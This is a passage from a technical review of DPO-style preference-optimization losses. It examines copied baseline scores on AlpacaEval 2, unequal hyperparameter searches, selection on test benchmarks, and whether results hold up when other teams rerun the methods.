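The ratio always lies between −1 and 1, and multiplying both rewards by a beta would not change it. In the example pair, it rises from 0.16 to 0.24 during training. The target for Mistral-Instruct is 0.45, so the loss would keep pushing the two responses apart. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, so pairs that have passed the target have little effect on the loss. Fan and colleagues set the target at a percentile of the starting model's ratios on the training pairs, using the 95th if a strong reward model ranked the responses and the 99.9th if a weak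 one did.

### Copied and new scores

The table lists LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2. AlphaDPO appears twice because two papers compare it with different DPO and SimPO scores.

| Method | Scores listed by | Mistral-Base: DPO / SimPO / new method | Mistral-Instruct: DPO / SimPO / new method | Instruct: gain over DPO / SimPO | DPO and SimPO scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | Liao and colleagues | 15.1 / 21.5 / 15.7 | 26.8 / 32.1 / 23.6 | −3.2 / −8.5 | Same as in *SimPO* |
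| AlphaDPO | Liao and colleagues | 15.1 / 21.5 / 21.0 | 26.8 / 32.1 / 32.3 | +5.5 / +0.2 | Same as in *SimPO* |
| AlphaDPO | Fan and colleagues | not tested | 20.3 / 30.2 / 32.3 | +12.0 / +2.1 | Different |
| ε-DPO | Liao and colleagues | 15.1 / 21.5 / 22.0 | 26.8 / 32.1 / 35.6 | +8.8 / +3.5 | Same as in *SimPO* |
| SimPER | Xiao and colleagues | 15.1 / 21.5 / 22.4 | 26.8 / 32.1 / 37.8 | +11.0 / +5.7 | Same as in *SimPO* |
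| RMiPO | Liao and colleagues | 15.1 / 21.5 / 22.3 | 26.8 / 32.1 / 38.1 | +11.3 / +6.0 | Same as in *SimPO* |
| ξ-DPO | Fan and colleagues | not tested | 20.3 / 30.2 / 33.2 | +12.9 / +3.0 | Different |

Xiao and colleagues reused all four of SimPO's settings, along with its training pairs, search ranges and decoding temperatures. Liao and colleagues also used all four settings. Fan and colleagues left out the Base settings and used four sets of self-generated pairs that SimPO's team had released: one for Mistral-7B-Instruct, two for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (ranked by PairRM and by ArmoRM) and one for Gemma-2-9B. None of the three papers reports a spread over seeds in its main results tables, so each score has to be treated as coming from a single training run.

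Xiao and colleagues list 84 scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench for the starting models and six existing methods, and all 84 match SimPO's main results table to the decimal. Liao and colleagues list the same 84 scores, plus the 12 that Xiao and colleagues report for SimPER. New training runs could not reproduce so many figures exactly. Yet both groups claim to have tuned the competing methods extensively and to report their best results.

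Both later papers repeat the misplaced Llama-3-Base scores from SimPO's main table, such as CPO's raw win rate of 8.1%, which confirms that they copied the scores. Liao and colleagues' paper appeared almost two years after SimPO.

It is less clear where Fan and colleagues got their scores. In both PairRM settings, their AlpacaEval 2 scores for the older methods differ from SimPO's, but all 16 MT-Bench scores match, so the two columns probably describe different training runs. Their win rates for AlphaDPO are identical to Liao and colleagues', so at least one team must have copied them.

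SimPO's settings were meant to spare later teams the retraining, and a copied score is a fair comparison if the new model goes through exactly the same evaluation. The simplest way to check this is to score the starting model again and compare the result with the published score. Xiao and Liao and their colleagues copied the starting model's score too, so readers can't tell from their tables whether their evaluation matched SimPO's.

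### The same method in different papers

Fan and colleagues' scores differ from those in the SimPO paper, which gives a rare chance to see how much a method's result depends on who reports it. The table shows LC win rates for Mistral-Instruct. The earlier SimPER score comes from Xiao and colleagues, and the other earlier scores come from the SimPO paper.

| Method | Earlier score | Fan and colleagues | Difference |
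|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1 | 19.0 | +1.9 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 20.3 | −6.5 |
| IPO | 20.3 | 22.3 | +2.0 |
| CPO | 23.8 | 26.2 | +2.4 |
| KTO | 24.5 | 19.4 | −5.1 |
| ORPO | 24.5 | 24.0 | −0.5 |
| R-DPO | 27.3 | 21.4 | −5.9 |
| SimPO | 32.1 | 30.2 | −1.9 |
| SimPER | 37.8 | 24.3 | −13.5 |

DPO's scores in the two papers differ by 6.5 points. That is more than SimPO's original lead over DPO in this setting (5.3 points) and more than twice ξ-DPO's lead over SimPO (3.0 points). In Meng and colleagues' results, DPO improves on the starting model by 9.7 points and ranks third among the seven methods that both papers include. In Fan and colleagues' table, it improves by only 1.3 points and ranks sixth, behind IPO, which it beat by 6.5 points in the earlier results.

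The starting model's score differs by 1.9 points even though neither team trained it, so this part of the spread must come from the evaluation, such as the decoding settings, the software or the judge. Fan and colleagues identify the judge only as GPT-4 Turbo, without giving the version. On Llama-3-Instruct, the starting model's score differs by about as much in the other direction (26.0% in *SimPO*, 24.0% in *ξ-DPO*). The evaluation is unlikely to explain all of DPO's drop. The three older methods that lose most, DPO, R-DPO and KTO, all multiply a log-ratio to the reference model by a beta from the same range, so a less suitable beta or learning rate could have lowered all three scores.

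The differences also change how the newer methods compare with older ones. β-DPO's LC win rate of 23.6% is 3.2 points below DPO's score in the SimPO paper's table but 3.3 points above DPO's score in Fan and colleagues' table. AlphaDPO leads SimPO by 0.2 or 2.1 points, depending on which scores are compared.

SimPER's reported results vary the most. Xiao and colleagues reported that it beat SimPO by 5.7 points on Mistral-Instruct, but when Fan and colleagues trained it themselves, it trailed SimPO by 5.9. Fan and colleagues attribute this to SimPER's lack of a margin. However, Xiao and colleagues allowed a search over four learning rates, while Fan and colleagues used only the one they had chosen for ξ-DPO, 6 × 10⁻⁷. That rate was among the four, so the rerun was not obviously unfair. One rerun can't show which score is typical, but a loss that is supposed to need no tuning should not score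 13.5 points lower when another team trains with it.

Such disagreements also occur when no language model acts as judge. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. On Mistral-Instruct, Xiao and colleagues report 22.9% for DPO, almost 15 points below SimPO's 37.5%, while Liao and colleagues report 51.8% for DPO, about 5 points above SimPO's 46.9%. The models may differ, or the two teams may have formatted the prompts or computed the scores differently.

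SimPO's lead over DPO on the LC win rate holds up better. In Fan and colleagues' table, SimPO leads in all four settings, by 2.0 to 9.9 points. On the raw win rate, DPO is slightly ahead in three of the four, by 0.1 to 1.9 points, but SimPO leads by 14.2 points on Mistral-Instruct.

### What the shared setting saved and what it cost

Reusing the setting mainly helped by letting small teams take part. Liao and colleagues trained on four A800 GPUs and measured about 6.2 hours for a SimPO run, 6.75 for RMiPO, almost 8 for DPO and about 10 for AlphaDPO. Fan and colleagues used four workstation GPUs. The public preference pairs also saved teams from generating and ranking about 300,000 responses for each Instruct setting.

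Copying the scores saved much more. Xiao and colleagues list search ranges, including four learning rates, that allow 12 combinations each for DPO, CPO and KTO, 16 for IPO, 48 for SimPO and 64 for SLiC-HF. Trying them all would take 164 runs per setting, or 656 for all four settings. At seven hours a run, a team with a single four-processor machine would need more than six months. Teams understandably copied the scores, although they could have rescored SimPO's released models for a few dollars each.

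The later papers contain new errors as well as inherited ones. In Xiao and colleagues' results for Mistral-Instruct, DPO and SimPO have scores identical to two decimals on GSM8K, ARC, TruthfulQA and Winogrande (35.25, 66.89, 68.40 and 76.32). Two different models are very unlikely to tie on four benchmarks, so someone probably pasted one method's scores into the other's row.

Repeated use of the same 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts is a more serious problem because checking a table can't reveal it. Picking the best of many equally good loss functions inflates the score, just as picking the best of many tuning runs does. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, roughly the standard error in Mistral-Instruct, the best of six loss functions that only equal SimPO will on average score about 1.6 points above SimPO's true score. The best of twenty will score about 2.4 points above it. Leads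 of this size are common in the table above, although nobody knows how many unsuccessful loss functions went unpublished.

Design choices can fit the benchmark in the same way. Fan and colleagues say the percentile in ξ-DPO follows from the strength of the ranking model, but they also list the 95th and 99.9th as the two values of a search range. On Mistral-Instruct, using the 95th instead of the 99.9th lowers the LC win rate from 33.2% to 29.3%, slightly below SimPO. On Llama-3-Instruct with ArmoRM, using the 99.9th instead of the 95th lowers it from 57.5% to 19.2%, and the model begins to repeat itself. The choice of percentile therefore matters a great deal, and the evidence that the rule picks the right one comes from the same benchmark used to compare ξ-DPO with other methods.

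Fan and colleagues also ran a more informative test on other data. They trained a model to turn questions into database queries, where running the query shows whether it is correct. ξ-DPO raised accuracy from 51.0% to 69.0%, and SimPO, with its original constants, raised it to 68.7%. ξ-DPO's advantage over SimPO therefore shrank to 0.3 points.

The main comparisons in the SimPER, RMiPO and ξ-DPO papers also drop one of the protocol's benchmarks, Arena-Hard, but keep AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. Xiao and Liao and their colleagues note that MT-Bench hardly separates the methods. The three papers' claims about chat quality therefore rest mostly on AlpacaEval 2, although SimPO's results had shown that a clear lead there can disappear on Arena-Hard.

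### Mistral-7B and newer models

Papers still used Mistral-7B in 2026, but no longer as the only model. In April, Liao and colleagues ran SimPO's original four settings, two of which use Mistral-7B. In May, Fan and colleagues used Mistral-Instruct alongside Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and chose it for their SimPER rerun. Lan's 2026 dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, includes a DPO variant called MaPPO and gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MaPPO adjusts the weight of the worse response using prior knowledge of how good each response is, and it can be added to SimPO, IPO or CPO. Lan evaluated it on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the three benchmarks used in the SimPO paper.

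Three works are too few to show how common each model is, but they suggest that researchers add newer models to the protocol instead of replacing Mistral-7B. Even the newer models, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, date from 2024. Keeping old models is practical because published scores and trained weights exist only for the models that earlier teams used.

The choice of model affects how large an improvement looks. In Fan and colleagues' table, SimPO's LC lead over DPO is 9.9 points on Mistral-Instruct, 3.6 and 3.7 on the two versions of Llama-3-Instruct, and 2.0 on Gemma 2. In the SimPO paper, the largest lead was also on Mistral-7B, though in the Base setting. A new loss therefore tends to look best against DPO on the oldest model in the protocol. The Gemma 2 models trained with DPO, SimPO and ξ-DPO all beat GPT-4 Turbo in more than 70% of comparisons after length control, so with a stronger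 starting model, win rates would soon approach the ceiling that made the first AlpacaEval hard to use.

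## Were the competing methods tuned as carefully as the new one?

When Fan and colleagues retrained DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct, it scored 6.5 points lower than in the SimPO paper, and an unsuitable beta or learning rate may account for part of the drop. Poor settings for DPO could also explain any reported win over it. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a common practice that can lead to such wins, in which researchers search many settings for their new method, then compare its best result with an older method at default settings. Meng and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had reported weak results for competing methods because they underestimated the importance of tuning, so they tuned every loss they compared. But they searched more settings for some losses than for others, and they left out some of the information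 a reader would need to judge the searches.

### The search ranges

In preliminary experiments, Meng and colleagues tried batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 and one to three epochs. A batch size of 128 and a single epoch generally worked best for every method, so they fixed both. They then tried four learning rates for each loss (3 × 10⁻⁷, 5 × 10⁻⁷, 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶) and several values of the constants in that loss.

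The table lists the number of combinations in each full grid. The last column shows how far above average the best run would score by luck alone if all settings were equally good and scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

| Method | Constants searched | Combinations | Lucky gain of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | beta: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 12 | 2.0 |
| KTO | beta: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 12 | 2.0 |
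| CPO | beta: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 12 | 2.0 |
| IPO | tau: 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | 16 | 2.1 |
| RRHF | weight of the SFT term: 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 10.0 | 16 | 2.1 |
| ORPO | weight of the preference term: 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 | 16 | 2.1 |
| R-DPO | three betas, four length penalties | 48 | 2.7 |
| SimPO | beta: 2.0, 2.5; gamma: 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 48 | 2.7 |
| SLiC-HF | four margins, four weights of the SFT term | 64 | 2.8 |

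DPO has one of the smallest search grids because it has only one constant, and SimPO's grid is four times as large. Meng and colleagues report the ranges but not how many combinations they ran, so the grid sizes are upper limits on that number.

The fixed amount of training could also have hurt DPO. Zephyr's DPO stage made about 6,000 updates, while one epoch at a batch size of 128 allows only about 500. But the shorter DPO run in the SimPO paper reached an LC win rate of 15.1% on AlpacaEval 2, while the released Zephyr model scored 13.4% in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024). The comparison is rough because the two papers' scores for the SFT model differ by almost a point. It doesn't prove that the shorter run was better, but it gives no sign that less training hurt DPO.

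### What 48 tries gain over 12

If $n$ runs are equally good and their scores vary independently with standard deviation $s$, the best one will on average score $s \cdot m_n$ above the true value. For normally distributed scores, $m_{12}$ is 1.63 and $m_{48}$ is 2.23. With $s$ at 1.2 points, the larger grid therefore gains

$$1.2 \times (2.23 - 1.63) \approx 0.7 \text{ points}.$$

SimPO leads DPO by 6.4 points in the Mistral-Base setting. The standard deviation of scores between equally good runs would have to be more than 10 points for the difference in tuning budget to produce that lead by luck.

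The runs are not fully independent, because they all use the same 805 prompts. If the shared prompts account for half of the variance, the gain from the larger grid falls to 0.5 points. Adding a seed effect of one point raises it to 0.8.

This calculation can be checked against the other methods in the table. R-DPO had the same tuning budget as SimPO, and its lead over DPO in LC win rate was 2.3, 0.5, −0.6 and 0.8 points in the four settings. The average is 0.75 points, almost exactly what its larger grid should gain by chance. SLiC-HF had the largest grid and still trailed DPO in every setting. SimPO's average lead over DPO was much larger, at 5.0 points.

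In Llama-3-Base, DPO also got extra attempts, because Meng and colleagues chose the decoding temperature by DPO's results. If all five temperatures they tried suited DPO equally well, picking the best result would raise its score by up to about 1.3 points, more than SimPO would gain from its larger grid. SimPO's lead is also smaller in this setting, at 3.8 points, than in the other three.

A larger search can produce a higher score by luck, but it can also find settings that are actually better. Trying 48 settings for DPO might turn up one that the 12-point grid missed. The possible gain depends on how sensitive DPO is to its settings and whether the grid covered the right region.

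### Was DPO's best beta at the edge of its range?

If the best value in a search is the lowest or highest one tried, a value outside the range may be better. Meng and colleagues list the values they chose for SimPO but not for DPO, so their paper does not show whether DPO's best beta was the lowest or highest they tried. They found that a smaller beta could raise the AlpacaEval 2 score in Mistral-Base, so 0.01, the lowest value in DPO's range, is a likely choice.

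Liu and colleagues tested lower values. They trained the same SFT model on UltraFeedback with five betas, and did the same with Tülu 2 7B, a Llama 2 model from the Allen Institute. They followed Zephyr's recipe of three epochs with a batch size of 32, but kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs instead of the last one. The last column shows how often the trained Mistral model assigned a higher DPO reward to the better response in held-out pairs.

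| Beta | Zephyr's SFT model, LC | Tülu 2 7B, LC | Zephyr's SFT model, pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 | – |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 71.8% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 74.4% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 75.1% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | unusable output | 76.6% |

On the Mistral model, 0.01 scored best of the five values, and halving it lowered the score by almost 4 points. The range in the SimPO paper therefore seems to have gone low enough, at least for Mistral-Base. It skipped 0.02, but that value scored no better than 0.01.

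Lowering beta from Zephyr's default of 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.2 points, which is within the noise for two independent scores. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the best beta is clearly smaller than the default, and the results for both models point that way. The difference is large enough to change which of two closely matched methods scores higher. They report that a well-chosen beta was critical for DPO to beat ORPO, which reversed the ranking published in the ORPO paper.

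The sweep also suggests that expanding DPO's grid from 12 settings to 48 would have raised its best score by about one point, too little to close the gap to SimPO. This estimate assumes that scores at the additional settings would vary as much as the five Mistral scores, whose standard deviation of 1.7 points includes both noise and real differences between the betas. It leaves out the learning rate, which Liu and colleagues did not vary.

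For Tülu 2, DPO's best beta is 0.02, and 0.01 is worse than the default. So a researcher who set beta to 0.01 on another model because of the Mistral results could end up with a weaker DPO baseline than if they had kept the default.

### SimPO's own settings

SimPO's chosen settings can be checked directly.

| Setting | Beta | Gamma | Learning rate | Gamma divided by beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.80 |
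| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, version 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.30 |

SimPO's chosen gamma is the highest value tried for Mistral-Base and the lowest for Mistral-Instruct, and its learning rate for Mistral-Base is the lowest tried. A wider search might therefore have raised its scores on Mistral-7B further. Meng and colleagues recommend a gamma between 0.5 and 1.5 as good in all settings, but both of their choices for Mistral-7B are outside that range.

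For version 0.2, which used better-ranked pairs, they went far beyond the published ranges for both beta and gamma. The new settings give much less weight to pairs that are already well separated, so training concentrates on the rest. In the example pair from the SimPO section, the better response leads by 0.48 per token after training. With a beta of 2.5 and a gamma of 1.4, the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.55. With a beta of 10 and a gamma of 3, it is 0.14, because the target lead is only 0.30 per token and the larger beta makes the weight fall faster once a pair has passed that target.

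Meng and colleagues don't mention extending DPO's range in a similar way for version 0.2. The 5.5-point LC lead in that comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the leads in the original settings, where they at least specified ranges for both methods. Liu and colleagues' results can't make up for this omission because they used different models and data.

### The reference model is a setting too

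By convention, almost every comparison uses a copy of the starting model as DPO's reference model, but DPO's formula works with any reference model.

Liu and colleagues first asked whether DPO needs a reference model at all. In one variant they used the response's log-probability alone as the reward. In another they used $\log \pi(x \mid y)$, which measures how well the response predicts the prompt. By Bayes' rule,

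$$\log \pi(x \mid y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y) + \log \pi(x),$$

and the last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels. What remains is the log-probability of the response with the prompt minus that without it, the quantity on which RMiPO later based its margin. Neither variant beat DPO at its best beta. SimPO's success doesn't contradict this, because both variants kept the rest of DPO's formula and did without length normalization.

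They then replaced the reference model with two more capable ones. This helped only when the stronger model was similar to the one being trained, probably in architecture or pretraining data.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, get a better reference model without looking for another one. They train a model with DPO or SimPO, then train the starting model again with DPO on the same pairs, using the first trained model as the reference. In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. In Pre-DPO, the starting weight depends on what the first run learned. With a beta of 0.1, a pair starts at $\sigma(0.1 \times 20) = 0.88$ if the first run widened the gap between its responses by 20, and at 0.27 if that run narrowed the gap by 10. The second run therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the model was able to learn in the first run, and less to those that may be mislabelled.

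On Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, each in a Base and an Instruct version, Pre-DPO's second run raised the LC win rate by an average of 2.5 points and the Arena-Hard score by 2.6. These gains are about half of SimPO's typical lead over DPO, so an unexamined convention can matter as much as many proposed losses. But Pre-DPO also uses two training runs instead of one, with a separate hyperparameter search for each.

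Pan and colleagues tuned all methods in two stages. They held the learning rate fixed while they searched for the best beta or gamma, then fixed those constants and searched for the best learning rate. With the ranges from the SimPO paper, this would take 6 runs for DPO and 15 for SimPO, instead of the 12 and 48 needed to try every combination. The two-stage search makes the budgets less unequal, but it can miss a good combination if the best learning rate depends on beta.

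### The best run and the typical run

Comparing the best results shows which loss can do better after a thorough search. Ahrabian and colleagues designed their experiments for people who can do only a few runs and need to know which loss usually does well. They compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO (DPO with length normalization) by training Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on one dataset about safety and helpfulness and testing it on prompts from another. A reward model scored the answers.

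Each method was tuned over the same learning rates and numbers of epochs, combined with five values of beta for DPO, six for LN-DPO, and 24 pairs of beta and gamma for SimPO. The whole study took about 86,000 GPU hours.

At their best, DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO were nearly equal. LN-DPO's mean score was 0.3% above DPO's, and SimPO's was 2.7% above DPO's, although SimPO had almost five times as many runs as DPO. In direct comparison, SimPO's best model beat DPO's 51.1% of the time and lost 47.5%. SimPO's answers were 23% shorter.

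The gaps between methods were larger when they weren't run at their best settings. Across the whole grid, SimPO and LN-DPO had higher average scores than DPO, and many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model. Ahrabian and colleagues also compared each method's run at the 75th percentile and reported a sharp drop for DPO, but its win rate against SimPO fell only from 47.5% to 44.3%.

This favours SimPO for users with small budgets, but the average depends on which settings were in the grid. DPO's betas ran from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, and SimPO's only from 1.0 to 2.5. A beta of 0.3 or 0.5 keeps a DPO model close to its starting point, so some runs could be expected to barely change the SFT model. Ahrabian and colleagues did widen each range until the results levelled off or became erratic, but a user who already knows to keep DPO's beta at or below 0.1 would still see fewer failures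 than they did.

LN-DPO was more stable than DPO even though it keeps the reference model. This suggests that length normalization, rather than dropping the reference model, makes a loss less sensitive to its settings. The results for the modified DPO on Mistral-Base also support this explanation.

### Choosing settings on the test benchmarks

The fair way to pick the best of the 12 or 48 runs is to use data that play no part in the final comparison. Meng and colleagues name neither a validation set nor a selection score. They say that the learning rate strongly affects benchmark performance, plot AlpacaEval 2 scores against beta and gamma, and mention relying only on automatic metrics while developing their Gemma 2 model. They most likely chose the settings using the same benchmarks on which they report results.

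If so, all the trained models' scores are somewhat too high, by up to the amounts in the last column of the first table. Most of this cancels when DPO is compared with SimPO. However, a researcher with 48 runs to choose from can also pick the one whose style the judge happens to score highly, for example because its answers are more detailed, and this effect may not cancel. The higher score would show up again on new prompts, but it would not mean that the answers are better.

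A simple remedy is to choose the settings on half of the AlpacaEval 2 prompts and report the score on the other half. The standard errors would grow by a factor of 1.4, raising the lead needed to rule out chance in Mistral-Base from 3.1 to 4.3 points. SimPO's lead there exceeds 4.3 points. Researchers could also choose the settings on AlpacaEval 2 and report the Arena-Hard score, without losing precision.

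The most obvious alternative to tuning on a benchmark is to use the loss on held-out pairs, which requires no extra computation. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, show that this works badly. They ran DPO with a dense grid of learning rates and betas on five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and scored the models on four chat benchmarks and seven benchmarks with fixed answers. For each size, they picked the run with the lowest held-out loss and measured how far it fell short on a scale from 0 (the best run in the grid) to 1 (the worst). The average shortfall was 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the others. For the smallest model, the run with the lowest loss scored worst on chat.

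One reason is that the same model has a different DPO loss at each beta, so differences in loss between runs with different betas partly reflect beta itself. But even among runs with the same beta, the rank correlation between lower loss and better overall scores ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on model size.

Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs is no better a guide. In Liu and colleagues' sweep of beta on the Mistral model, accuracy rose steadily as beta fell and was highest at 0.005, where the chat score was lowest.

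Other researchers use a weaker criterion and tune only until training is stable. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this when they trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback with DPO, and they averaged their results over three trials. Stable training was enough for them to study what lowering the probability of the worse response does at different stages of training, but it is not enough for ranking loss functions against each other, because many settings can be stable and still give scores several points apart.

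It would be better to set aside some UltraFeedback prompts, have the models answer them, and let a judge compare the answers. Mahadik and colleagues provide some support for this. Their four chat benchmarks ranked the settings similarly, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84, so a setting chosen on one chat test will often do well on another. Two open models acting as judges also agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.90 for every size except the smallest, so the judge used to choose a setting doesn't have to be the one that produces the final scores.

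### Settings do not carry over

Mahadik and colleagues also show how much the choice matters. On Qwen3-4B, the best of 16 combinations scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, which means the better model should win 84.5% of comparisons. DPO gained 176 points over the SFT model, and the worst combinations made the model worse than it was at the start.

SimPO's leads over DPO can be converted to the same Elo scale using the odds of beating the opponent model. An LC win rate of 21.5% instead of 15.1% is a lead of about 75 points, and 32.1% instead of 26.8% is about 44. These conversions are rough because the benchmarks and opponents differ. Still, the difference between good and bad settings of one loss is several times as large as the difference between two tuned losses. DPO did not lose anything like 295 points in the SimPO paper, because Meng and colleagues searched a sensible range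 of settings. It could lose that much in a paper that runs it with a single borrowed setting.

Borrowing hyperparameters is risky because the best values change from case to case. On Qwen3, the best learning rate fell as the models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the ranking of hyperparameter settings could differ considerably even between neighbouring sizes. The team also repeated part of the grid with UltraFeedback in place of their main dataset, starting from the same SFT models, and found that settings did not reliably transfer between the two datasets. It was therefore right to tune DPO separately for each of SimPO's four experimental setups. Later papers that use the UltraFeedback prompts with new responses cannot safely copy DPO's hyperparameters as well.

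Better tuning need not take much more computing. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings after 20% to 30% of training helps predict the final ranking. Running 48 settings for a quarter of the usual training would take about as much computing as 12 full runs, so DPO could have a search as large as SimPO's with roughly the computing its present search uses. The study covers only DPO, and it remains unclear whether SimPO's settings are equally hard to transfer.

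### What tuning for chat scores costs

The learning rate also affects abilities that AlpacaEval 2 hardly measures. After users complained that the released Llama 3 models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge, Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates. The GSM8K and MMLU scores come from prompts without worked examples, so they differ from those in earlier sections.

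| Model | AlpacaEval 2, LC | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, 10 × 10⁻⁷ (released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10 × 10⁻⁷ raises the LC win rate by 9.1 points and lowers the mathematics score by 19.6 points. A researcher who looks only at chat scores will pick the last row. That row has the highest learning rate in the grid, so an even higher rate might have raised the chat score further. Anyone unwilling to lose more than two points on GSM8K would pick the second-to-last row.

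That choice would also change the comparison with DPO, whose LC win rate on the same kind of data is 48.2%. SimPO leads DPO by 5.5 points at the higher learning rate and trails it by 3.6 at the lower one. The lower-rate result doesn't show that DPO is better, because DPO's score came with a similar drop in mathematics and Meng and colleagues do not give the learning rate behind it. To find out which method is better, they would have to run both at several learning rates and compare their chat scores at an equal drop in mathematics.

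The trade-off does not always appear. On Gemma 2, SimPO's LC win rate stayed between 71.0% and 72.4% across three learning rates, and its GSM8K score stayed between 87.4% and 88.3%. All three win rates were higher than the single DPO run's 67.8%, so SimPO's lead does not depend on picking the best of three runs. On Qwen3-4B, Mahadik and colleagues found the opposite pattern with DPO, which scored best on chat benchmarks at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ and on benchmarks with fixed answers at a rate five times as high.

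The protocol would also have produced different winners with a different target. Meng and colleagues tested all their models on six benchmarks with fixed answers, covering general knowledge, science questions, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics. The table shows the averages.

| Setting | Starting model | DPO | SimPO | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 57.34 | 59.16 | 59.27 | KTO, 63.42 |
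| Mistral-Instruct | 65.45 | 65.93 | 65.56 | DPO, 65.93 |
| Llama-3-Base | 62.30 | 63.51 | 63.41 | ORPO, 65.34 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 66.89 | 65.86 | 65.25 | CPO, 67.20 |

The average scores of DPO and SimPO are never more than 0.7 points apart, and in three of the four settings another loss beats both. In Mistral-Base, KTO leads by more than 4 points, mostly because it raised the GSM8K score from 28.1% to 38.5% while DPO and SimPO lowered it to about 22%. On AlpacaEval 2, the same KTO model is 8.4 points behind SimPO. The team probably selected these models for their chat scores, so the averages may understate what each loss could reach if someone tuned it for knowledge and reasoning.

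## Re-runs on UltraFeedback that isolate the loss function

Papers that introduce a DPO variant often change more than the loss. They may skip the SFT stage, add a constant to tune, or train for longer. Two studies tried to remove these differences while still using UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval 2. Gorbatovski and colleagues (February 2025, since revised for a 2026 conference) trained models with eight losses, using the same two stages for each. *RainbowPO*, from Columbia University and Capital One, separated the variants into components and added these to DPO one at a time.

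### Giving ORPO and ASFT an SFT stage and a beta

The designers of ORPO and of a close relative, ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning), wanted to do SFT and preference optimization in one stage. Both losses therefore combine an SFT term, which raises the probability of the better response, with a preference term, and neither uses a reference model. The preference terms are built on the log-odds of a response,

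$$o(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}, \qquad p(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|},$$

where $p(y)$ is the geometric average of the probabilities of the response's tokens. With $\lambda$ as the weight of the preference term, the losses for one pair are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log\sigma\big(o(y_w) - o(y_l)\big),$$
$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda\big[\log\sigma(o(y_w)) + \log\sigma(-o(y_l))\big].$$

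Since $\sigma(o(y)) = p(y)$, ASFT's preference term is $-\log p(y_w) - \log(1-p(y_l))$, which already contains the SFT term. ORPO's preference term equals ASFT's plus a correction that is never positive. Gorbatovski and colleagues concluded that the extra SFT term might be redundant and that a separate SFT stage could be more effective.

The test used Llama 3.1 8B, with UltraFeedback for both stages. The search for the one-stage versions covered three learning rates, four values of $\lambda$, and one or two epochs.

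| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | LC | Raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| ORPO in one stage | 14.8 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1 | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| ASFT in one stage | 14.5 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| SFT, then ASFT with its SFT term | 11.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT, then ASFT without its SFT term | 16.4 | 11.9 | 10.6 |
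| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 20.0 | 17.5 |

ORPO gains more than 9 points and matches DPO on the LC win rate. The gain comes from dropping ORPO's SFT term once a separate SFT stage has replaced it. The stage alone is not enough, because ORPO with the term scores no better after an SFT stage than without one. The term may still help preserve mathematical ability. When Meng and colleagues added an SFT term to SimPO, the model kept more of that ability, although its chat score also fell sharply. Gorbatovski and colleagues report no mathematics scores for these Llama models.

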